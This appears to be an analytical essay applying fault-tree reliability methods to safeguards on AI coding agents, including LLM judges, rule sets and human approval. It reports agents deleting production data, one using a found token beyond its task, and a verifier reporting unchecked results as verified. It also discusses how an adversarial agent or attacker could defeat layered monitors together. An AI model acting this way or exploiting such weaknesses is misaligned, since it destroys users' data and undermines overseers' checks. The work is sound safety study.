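| AND | Multiply the probabilities | Take the lowest rating |
| OR | Combine the probabilities of all inputs | Take the highest rating |

A minimal cut set that contains both kinds of event gets a probability and an attack rating. The method cannot always rank two such sets, because one may have the higher probability and the other the higher attack rating. The AND rule also does not account for the number of steps, so an attack with ten medium steps gets the same rating as an attack with one.

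Their 2015 paper, *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account*, applies these ratings to an infusion pump. The top event is a wrong dose with no alarm. With assumed failure rates, its probability from accidents alone is about one in ten million. But one minimal cut set consists entirely of two attack steps, both rated high, so the result for the pump is the pair (10⁻⁷, high). The probability alone would make the pump look very safe because it leaves out the attacks.

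Steiner and Liggesmeyer recommend adding a safeguard for such sets, so that the attack succeeds only if the safeguard also fails by accident. The combined probability then cannot exceed that of the accidental failure. This limit does not hold if the attacker can cause the failure or wait for it to happen.

Safety and security can also conflict. Kolb and colleagues use the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. They surveyed 14 ways of modelling safety and security together and found that none had introduced new constructs for such interactions.

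*Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) has since modelled one of them, in which the response to a fault creates a new opening for an attacker. In its simulated chemical plant, an attacker could reach the critical failure only when the model included the plant's safety procedures. Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks should be checked for the same problem, because it passes decisions from the judge to a person. In Anthropic's study, people caught far fewer of the planted commands than the judge did, although someone who has just seen several blocks may be more careful.

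### Opponents who make safeguards fail together

The main objection to borrowing these methods from engineering came from a reader of the online magazine Foom, responding to an article about Dung and Mai's study of shared weaknesses among alignment techniques. The reader argued that it doesn't matter whether failures are normally correlated, because an intelligent adversary can make unrelated failures happen at the same time. The reader concluded that AI safety should learn only from fields that face such adversaries. The article's author accepted the criticism.

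Suppose the agent could describe a harmful command in 1,000 ways. The judge misses 100 of them and the approver misses 100, with 10 in common. If the descriptions arise by accident and are equally likely, the joint miss rate is 1%, as independence predicts. But an opponent who finds one of those 10 descriptions can use it to get past both safeguards every time. The lack of correlation on ordinary cases gives no protection against this opponent, so security depends on how hard the 10 are to find.

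This is a good reason to distrust a joint miss rate from ordinary use, but not to give up on probability. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that probabilistic reasoning is valid for security and that some basic insights about redundant systems carry over. Probabilities can express a defender's uncertainty about what an opponent knows and how long the opponent will keep trying. The estimates would have to come from tests in which somebody tries to defeat the safeguards.

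The tree is still useful without such estimates, because minimal cut sets do not depend on probabilities. M is a single point of failure whether the inventory is out of date or someone has falsified it. The dependency table shows that the judge and the approver both rely on the agent's description, so an opponent who controls that description can influence both. If the approver also had to check an inventory that the agent could not edit, the opponent would have to corrupt that inventory too. A key that lacks permission to delete backups cannot be used to delete them, however persuasive the description is.

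Larger cut sets offer less reassurance against an opponent than against accidents, because one opponent can try to cause four faults that would rarely coincide by chance. The agent itself could be that opponent. In the minimal cut set {w₀, s₀, j₀, h₀}, the agent knowingly proposes a forbidden deletion and then fails to stop and ask. If it intends to delete the data, both events follow from that intention, and it can also word its request to persuade the judge and the approver. An opponent will also look for routes to failure that are missing from the tree, so a tree with no single points of failure is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for a pump.

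In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) analyses agent systems that an attacker has compromised. He finds that either authorisation enforced outside the LLM or separately protected recovery is enough to close every route to the harm in his model.

### Two meanings of "cut set"

Matsuoka uses "cut set" for a set of conditions to block, because blocking them all cuts every route to the harm. Fault tree analysts call such a set a path set. With K free to vary, the database agent's {K, b₀} is a minimal path set, or a cut set in Matsuoka's terminology, because the company can recover its data if neither event occurs.

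The difference matters most when a cut set has only one member. In a fault tree, a minimal cut set with one event is a single point of failure. In Matsuoka's sense, blocking the one condition in the set is enough to prevent the harm. Helmer and colleagues use the fault tree meaning, so readers may find both meanings in the security literature. They can tell which one a paper uses by checking whether the harm follows when everything in the set occurs, or becomes impossible when nothing in the set occurs.

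## Agent incidents in which one misjudgment passed several safeguards

In three accidents in 2026, a coding agent destroyed live data that it had apparently mistaken for something disposable, much as the hypothetical database agent does. People reported the commands, settings and losses, but the agent's beliefs are inferred from those reports. In the two trees below, (R) marks reports and (I) marks inferences.

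The database agent's top event required permanent data loss. In two of these accidents, a cloud provider eventually restored the data, so they need a milder top event in which the agent deletes production data and the owner has no recent backup that they can restore without the provider's help.

### The DataTalks.Club course platform

On 26 February the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a platform holding two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings. He describes the loss in his Substack post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to add a website to the platform's setup on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file.

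1. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform found no existing infrastructure and began building everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev did not notice.
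5. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, which would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.
6. The command deleted the production database, its network and servers, and its automated snapshots.

AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

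```
The agent deletes production, and the owner has no
recent backup that he can restore   (top event)
└── AND
    ├── The agent runs "destroy" with a state file
    │   that lists production (R)
    │   └── M: the agent takes the file for a list of
    │          duplicates (I)
    ├── Terraform does not ask for confirmation
    │   └── A: automatic approval is on
    │          (R; house event: true)
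    ├── Grigorev lets the command run (R)
    │   └── M (I)
    └── The snapshots do not restore the data (R)
        └── K: deleting the database deletes its snapshots
               (R; house event: true)
```

The formula is T = M·A·M·K, which reduces to M·A·K. With A and K fixed as true, the only minimal cut set is {M}.

M reached Grigorev through the agent's explanation. Terraform had built both the production system and the duplicates, so the explanation fitted both, and he could not tell from it which of them the command would delete. His failure was a command fault rather than simple inattention. He had caught the first error earlier that evening, when a list of resources contradicted what he expected to see.

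The basic event that endangered production was the return of the old state file. The "destroy" command removes only what the state file lists, so with the old file still missing, it would have deleted the duplicates and spared production. An analyst relying on press coverage would have chosen a different basic event. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop that confused the software about what was real, but that mistake explains only the duplicates.

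### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request. Nine seconds later the production database and its backups were gone, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had no booking records for the customers at their counters. The *Railway API* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the loss to 24 April.

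When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model's later explanation is not a record of what produced the command, so this is weaker evidence than the confession Crane calls it. The misjudgment is plausible, but it belongs in the fault tree as an inference.

Several safeguards were nominally in place:

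| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the deletion |
|---|---|
| Prompt rules against guessing and against unrequested destructive commands | The agent did not follow them |
| Separate staging and production environments | The token worked in both |
| A token created only for managing domain names | It had authority over the whole account |
| A 48-hour period for undoing deletions | It applied in Railway's dashboard but not to direct requests |
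| Backups of the volume | Deleting the volume took them away too |

The false belief about staging can explain only part of the first failure and none of the others. It would make a deletion seem less dangerous, but the agent acknowledged that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the version control program, so it may not have applied to a storage volume.

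The other four safeguards did not depend on what anyone believed. The tree represents them as house events: C (the token can delete production), U (the request takes effect immediately), and K (deleting the volume also deletes its backups).

```
The agent deletes production, and the owner has no
recent backup that he can restore   (top event)
└── AND
    ├── The agent requests the deletion (R)
    │   └── OR
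    │       ├── M: it believes that the deletion will
    │       │      affect only staging (I)
    │       └── w₀: it has some other reason
    ├── C   (R; house event: true)
    ├── U   (R; house event: true)
    └── K   (R; house event: true)
```

With the house events true, T = M + w₀. Both {M} and {w₀} are minimal cut sets, so sending that request for any reason would have been enough to cause T. At DataTalks.Club, a second decision-maker let the misjudgment through, whereas at PocketOS nobody else had to approve the agent's action once it held the token.

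Crane and Railway disagree about C. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. He does not describe a token limited to domain names. C was true on the day of the incident under both accounts, so the dispute matters more for assigning blame than for the fault tree.

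Railway, which keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, recovered the database. Its chief executive had told Crane so by 27 April, and the recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC, also cites both Crane and Railway for the recovery. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, when Anthropic only supplied the model. An analyst who copied that error into a dependency table would give two companies the same vendor label and might flag a common cause that did not exist.

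### The production database used as a scratch copy

The account of the July accident comes from one pseudonymous Reddit post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to 28 July, although one of the reports it collects gives early August. Antipov (2026) had already retold the post on 30 July in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

By that account, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure, to compare two versions of the structure. The comparison needs a scratch copy called a shadow database, but the agent gave Prisma the production database's address instead, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content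 from backups and other sources, so the top event here is only that the agent wipes the production database.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma, by design, wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Let M be the agent's use of the wrong address, C its unrestricted access to production, and P the wipe without a prompt. The tree is T = M·C·P, and with C and P fixed as true, {M} is again the only minimal cut set.

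Antipov writes that the agent took production for a temporary environment. The command shows only that the agent put the wrong address in the field, which could equally have been a slip. The developer had no isolated environment, restricted role or manual confirmation, so M had few safeguards to pass. But an LLM judge or a human approver might also have allowed the command, because it looked like a comparison and only one of its settings made it dangerous. Prisma already blocked agents from running its most destructive commands until a person consented, but it may not have counted a comparison among them.

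### Evidence that no agent acted on

Three accidents are too few to show whether agents usually lack the information to catch their mistakes or have it and fail to use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, using 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which agents research answers to questions, and seven came from a second collection.

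Claude read each run in full and filled in 38 fields under a written protocol. It identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, traced how the fault spread, and recorded whether anything had contradicted it and, if so, how the agents responded. The researchers report no check of agreement with human annotators, but they did compare the results with human labels for the decisive mistake in the 88 Who&When runs. Claude's placement of the fault was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11.

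Faults typically entered 18% of the way through a run. Of these, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were fabricated facts or results. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence and did not act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

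In 29 runs (31%), an agent or tool flagged a problem, most often the agent that had made the error or the one coordinating the team. None of the responses removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so they returned to the same loop.

That zero is partly due to the method. The sample contains only failed runs, and the protocol records a fault only if its consequences carried through to the failure, which excludes any fault the agents fully corrected. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the fault later than the human label, the agents had repaired the earlier mistake and a different one caused the failure. The study therefore can't show how often correction works, though it does show that many failures happen after an alarm.

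Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards would have seen the error and been able to act on it:

| Safeguard | Runs it would have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was the most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 70 | 11 |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
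| Recording the source of each stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |

The first row describes a judge that reads the underlying observations. A judge that sees only the agent's description of a command would not catch all the same errors. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

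These are judgements about transcripts, because the researchers did not rerun any task with a safeguard added. The tasks were mostly short and took place in sandboxes, and no run changed a shared or outside system. The figures are better evidence of how false beliefs survive than of how agents come to delete databases.

### Detection and correction as separate events

A tree that has a single event for "the monitor misses the error" leaves out the runs in which something raised an alarm and the error survived. The branch needs two causes:

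```
The safeguard does not stop the error
└── OR
    ├── Nothing flags the error in time
    └── Something flags the error, but the response
        leaves it in place
```

If a monitor flags 90% of errors and the response corrects half of those (illustrative figures), the safeguard stops 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of errors and fails on 55%. Even if the monitor flagged every error, the safeguard would still fail on 50%. A monitor whose alerts nobody acts on stops no errors, so it should not appear as an extra input to an AND gate.

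One misjudgment can lead to both causes. An agent that believes a server is disposable sees no need to raise an alarm and has reason to dismiss anyone else's. An alarm can also come too late. In the July accident, the agent itself reported the damage, but only after Prisma had wiped the tables.

Responding to an alarm can also cause harm. The first alarm worked at DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev saw the unexpected list and stopped the agent, but the clean-up afterwards deleted production. An analyst should treat a corrective action like any other command, with its own causes and safeguards.

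### Hindsight and missing incidents

In all three reconstructions the misjudgment is a single point of failure, but that result depends on which conditions the analyst fixes as true. The PocketOS deletion required M, C, U and K together. If the analyst instead assumed the agent's mistake and treated the token's authority as the event, the token would be the single point of failure. Fixing the token's authority as true is reasonable because it was present every day, unlike the mistake. But a company that reads only {M} may try to improve the agent and overlook the other three conditions, which it or its provider could change.

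A fault tree drawn after an accident also shows mainly the path that occurred, and the analyst has to decide how far back to trace it. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month. That decision looks like a cause in hindsight, though thousands of similar decisions to save money presumably cause no accident.

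Evidence also looks clearer in hindsight, and when Claude searched for contradictions, it already knew that every run in the study had failed. Wang and colleagues did not annotate successful runs, so nobody can tell from their data how often agents ignore contradictory evidence and still succeed.

Investigators can blame the wrong component even when they have a full transcript. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of Who&When, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators nevertheless blamed an agent every time, and in 21 cases they blamed a different agent from the one the filter had stopped. A fault tree that included only agents' mistakes would omit this failure.

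Published accidents are a biased sample, partly because successful interventions rarely make news. Grigorev and Crane chose to write about their losses, but larger companies may dispute that AI was involved. Nolan describes internal Amazon documents that named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages until somebody removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

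Minor losses attract less attention than dramatic ones, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Repeated mistakes of this kind are a good reason to include "the agent takes something real for something disposable" in a new tree. They can't be used to estimate its probability, because nobody has counted the clean-ups in which agents made no such mistake.

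## Measurements of how often safeguards fail together

Researchers measure how often safeguards fail together by giving every case to every safeguard, because logs and published accidents can't show this. Software engineers ran similar experiments on programs in the 1980s.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Some engineers at the time wanted a computer to run several versions, each written by a different team, and use the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. For the experiment, students at two universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch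 an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on only about 126 inputs.

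About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. One shared fault was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One student's program failed 231 times because of this, and another's failed 37 times, each time on an input where the first program also failed.

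Programs that share a fault don't always fail together, however. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. An engineer could not have predicted how often the programs would fail together just by counting the faults they shared.

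Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only one application and that writing separate versions of a program may still be useful. Supporters of that method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models, run through five coding tools, with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents made the same mistake, calculating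 the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. One very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387, but two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members made the same mistakes.

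### Why difficulty alone can cause this

Two programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this with a short argument. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write which fail on input x. If an engineer picks two of these programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, with E for the average, gives

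P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case two programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same applies to LLM judges. Suppose that nine out of ten harmful actions are easy to recognise and a judge misses 5% of them, while the tenth is hard and a judge misses it 55% of the time (illustrative figures). Each judge then misses 10% overall. Two such judges miss

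0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325,

or 3.25% of harmful actions together, rather than 1%. Nothing connects the two judges in this example. On any given action, knowing that one missed it says nothing about the other.

A voting system can need many more versions of a program when some inputs are harder than others, because the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single version fails on about two inputs in ten thousand. A majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but reaching that rate takes 17 versions when difficulty varies.

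Different kinds of safeguard may find different cases hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the formula for two AI systems with separate roles, one that writes software and one that checks it. If b(x) and t(x) are their failure probabilities on case x, the probability that both fail is

E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both safeguards, and zero if difficulty for one is uncorrelated with difficulty for the other. If it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. This is the mathematical argument for combining safeguards that work in different ways, though only measurement can show whether a given pair has a low covariance.

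### Errors that language models share

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any relationship between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so better judges will not necessarily share fewer errors.

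That measure only covers questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) comes closer to measuring a joint miss rate. Nine LLM judges labelled about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them (5.1%). If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. This statistic, called φ (phi), is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts it into an effective number of independent votes:

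9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent judges. But they labelled items rather than deciding whether to allow an agent's actions, and all of them were language models.

### Rules and judges on the same agent actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint misses on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions a safeguard should block, 379 as actions it should allow, and 180 as actions it should warn about. The study tested a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns, and four LLM judges (Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5). Each safeguard judged every action, regardless of what the others had decided.

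Two pairs of safeguards with similar individual miss rates gave very different results on the 560 harmful actions:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Haiku missed about half of the actions that Opus missed. The rules were slightly less accurate than Haiku overall, but they missed only about one in eight of the actions that Opus missed.

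To compare combinations of different sizes, Yang counts multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent safeguards that would give the measured joint miss rate, if each missed harmful actions at the geometric mean of the real safeguards' rates:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate).

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, so their geometric mean is simply 59/560 = 0.1054. Their joint miss rate is 29/560 = 0.0518. The calculation is

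n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = (−2.96) / (−2.25) ≈ 1.32.

Two judges gave as much protection as 1.32 independent ones. The rules and Opus have a joint miss rate of 0.0125, and the geometric mean of their individual miss rates is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so together they gave as much protection as 2.06 independent safeguards.

The count is lowest when the other safeguards also miss everything that the most accurate one misses. This minimum is 1 if they all have the same miss rate and higher if their rates differ. For example, suppose one safeguard misses 50%, another misses 10%, and the first misses everything the second does. The joint miss rate is then 10% and the count is 1.54, even though the less accurate safeguard adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the minimum beside each result. It is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus.

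The judges could also answer "review", which passes the decision to a person. The figures so far count that answer as a catch. The next table shows both ways of counting:

| Combination | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| All three Claude judges | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Opus | 2.06 | 2.09 |
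| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

By either count, the four judges together provided less protection than two independent safeguards would. The figures for the largest combination are very uncertain because only two actions got past all five safeguards.

### From the joint miss rate to a beta factor

The result for Haiku and Opus also gives a beta factor, the fraction of each judge's misses that would have to come from a shared cause. Putting their figures into the earlier formula, βQ + ((1 − β)Q)², gives

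0.1054β + 0.0111(1 − β)² = 0.0518.

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting terms turns this into a quadratic equation:

0.0111β² + 0.0832β − 0.0407 = 0.

The positive solution is β ≈ 0.46. As a check, the shared part is 0.46 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0485 and the separate part is (0.54 × 0.1054)² ≈ 0.0032, which add up to 0.0517, or the measured 5.2% after rounding.

With a β of 0.46, the model predicts that any number of similar judges will all miss at least 0.46 × 10.5%, or about 4.8%, of the actions. The three Claude judges did slightly better than that limit, all missing the same 26 of the 560 actions (4.6%), even though Sonnet was less accurate than the other two. Differences in difficulty between actions could also produce the same β with no common event for an engineer to find.

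### What a new safeguard adds

A safeguard's own miss rate poorly predicted how much it added to other safeguards. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three missed but an additional safeguard caught. Counting "review" as a miss, the rules caught 86 across the four groups and a fourth judge caught 22.

Adding rules written for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the number of harmful actions it caught that the judges missed stayed at 86, because the judges had already caught what the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions but caught nine that three judges had missed. A company that chose between these two improvements by their separate test scores would pick the cloud rules, even though they added nothing to what the judges caught.

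### Limits of the comparison

The rules did well partly because the test suited them. They missed only about 6% in two of the three sets of actions. One of those sets had been used to tune the rules, and for the other, the project's developers had added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The third set had 87 harmful actions from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud identity, secrets and databases, and the rules missed 46 of them (52.9%). A rule set that misses 53% of harmful actions lets through about half of what a judge misses, even if its misses are independent of the judge's.

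Yang also did not establish that the rules and judges fail independently. The study compared the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules also miss it with the odds when the rules catch it. The ratio of these odds is 1 if the failures are independent. Yang decided in advance to accept independence only if the data confined the ratio to between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs tested met this criterion after correction for multiple testing. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. There were only a few joint misses, so the data were compatible with both independence and strong dependence.

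Adding a judge from another vendor helped little. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on 431 of the harmful actions. When paired with each of the other four judges, it gave between 1.26 and 1.43 multiplication-equivalent layers, about the same as a pair of Claude judges. When paired with the rules, it gave about 1.84. The GPT-5.5 judge had seemed more independent of the Claude judges, but half of that advantage disappeared when "review" no longer counted as a catch.

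Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a "review" answer counted as a catch or a miss. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other judge. Its miss rate was 9.8%, about the same as the others, if those answers count as misses, but counting them as catches lowers it to 1.4% and makes GPT-5.5 the most accurate judge by a wide margin. In all five reversals, counting "review" as a catch favored the judge that used it most. Whether a "review" answer is a catch depends on the person who receives the request. In the database agent's case, that person would read the agent's false description and approve the deletion.

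The provider also changed one of the judges during the test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response. The switch affected 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar set and 32% in the set used to tune the rules, so comparing the judge's results on the two sets also partly compares the two models.

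Yang had planned to keep only batches from the more common version, but this would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all of them and disclosed the change. The contrast between rules and judges held for each version separately. It also held when Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, although individual miss rates changed a lot. For instance, Sonnet missed 95 harmful actions in the main test, but an earlier version missed 21 in the repeat.

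Yang's test has two further limits for use in a fault tree. Its actions did not come from an attacker trying to defeat these particular safeguards, and the safeguards saw only the text of each action. A command to delete a server reads the same whether or not the agent has identified that server correctly, so the database agent's M could get past both a rule and a judge even if their misses in the test were unrelated.

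### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how often safeguards fail together when an attacker adapts to them. They tested seven safeguards that protect a chatbot from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. The seven were two filters on the prompt's text, two detectors that read the model's internal activity, a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that alters copies of a prompt and compares the model's responses to them. The main tests used 100 harmful requests and Vicuna, a small open model that refuses relatively little.

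They distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse:

- **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability:** can an attacker get the same harmful request past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each one?
- **Prompt-level co-failure:** do two safeguards both fail on the same prompt?
- **Assembled-stack residual:** how often does an attacker succeed against all the safeguards working together?

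Each safeguard's vulnerability rate, the joint miss rate on a set of prompts, and the failure rate of the assembled system don't put limits on one another. Suppose that for every request, an attacker finds one prompt that only safeguard A misses and another that only safeguard B misses. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on 100% of requests, but their joint miss rate on those prompts is zero. The zero doesn't show that the assembled system is safe, because the attacker might find a third prompt that both miss. Safeguards can also interfere with one another when one changes the text that the next one reads.

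In Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements of behaviour-level co-vulnerability, the correlation (φ) between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs that excluded the guard model. When they attacked the model repeatedly with no safeguards, the successes of two runs correlated at 0.62 on average, because some requests were easier to get through than others. The highest pair exceeded that average by only 0.026, which is too little to distinguish from chance, so even a correlation of 0.65 is not evidence of a shared weakness here.

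A high correlation can also be misread as shared weakness when the safeguards block nothing. In the prompt-level results, where every safeguard faced the same 800 prompts, two safeguards had a φ of 1.00 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own answers. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such test.

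Attacks on the assembled safeguards gave a different result from tests of each one separately. The prediction in this table is the share of requests that got past every safeguard when the attacker faced them one at a time:

| Combination | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |

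With all seven safeguards, the differences between predicted and observed attack success are too small to mean much. The guard model provided nearly all the protection, so the other six added little that the experiment could detect. Without the guard model, the attacker succeeded clearly more often than predicted. The prediction counts the requests on which every safeguard failed, so it does not assume that safeguards fail independently. However, it does not account for an attacker who searches for a prompt that defeats all of them at once.

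Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none performed better than its stronger member alone. The seven safeguards together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests.

Even the guard model's success depended on the attacker, as it let through 3% of attempts with one attack method and 19% with another, although the second method used only about a thirtieth as many tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measured correlation describes one combination of safeguards, attacker and protected model, and may not apply to others. Their results come from two small models that companies no longer consider advanced, and from single prompts instead of agents' actions.

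### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

Safeguards might fail together because some harmful cases are hard to recognise, or because the safeguards work in similar ways and share blind spots. An analyst can use the measured joint miss rate to calculate the probability of a top event without knowing which explanation is right. But choosing a repair requires knowing the cause, because replacing a judge with a different kind of safeguard removes a shared blind spot but may not help with cases that are hard for any safeguard to recognise.

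Yang tried to separate the effect of difficult actions from that of a shared mechanism by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many other safeguards missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which safeguards supplied the score and how "review" was counted. Yang concludes that the share cannot be determined from the data, and that the unexplained remainder does not prove a shared mechanism.

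The score also has a weakness when it comes from other LLM judges. If all the judges share a blind spot, they will all miss the same actions, and those actions will look difficult. Yang also tested whether disguised commands fool several judges at once. Disguised commands got past two judges together less often than ordinary commands did, though some of these tests involved only a few cases.

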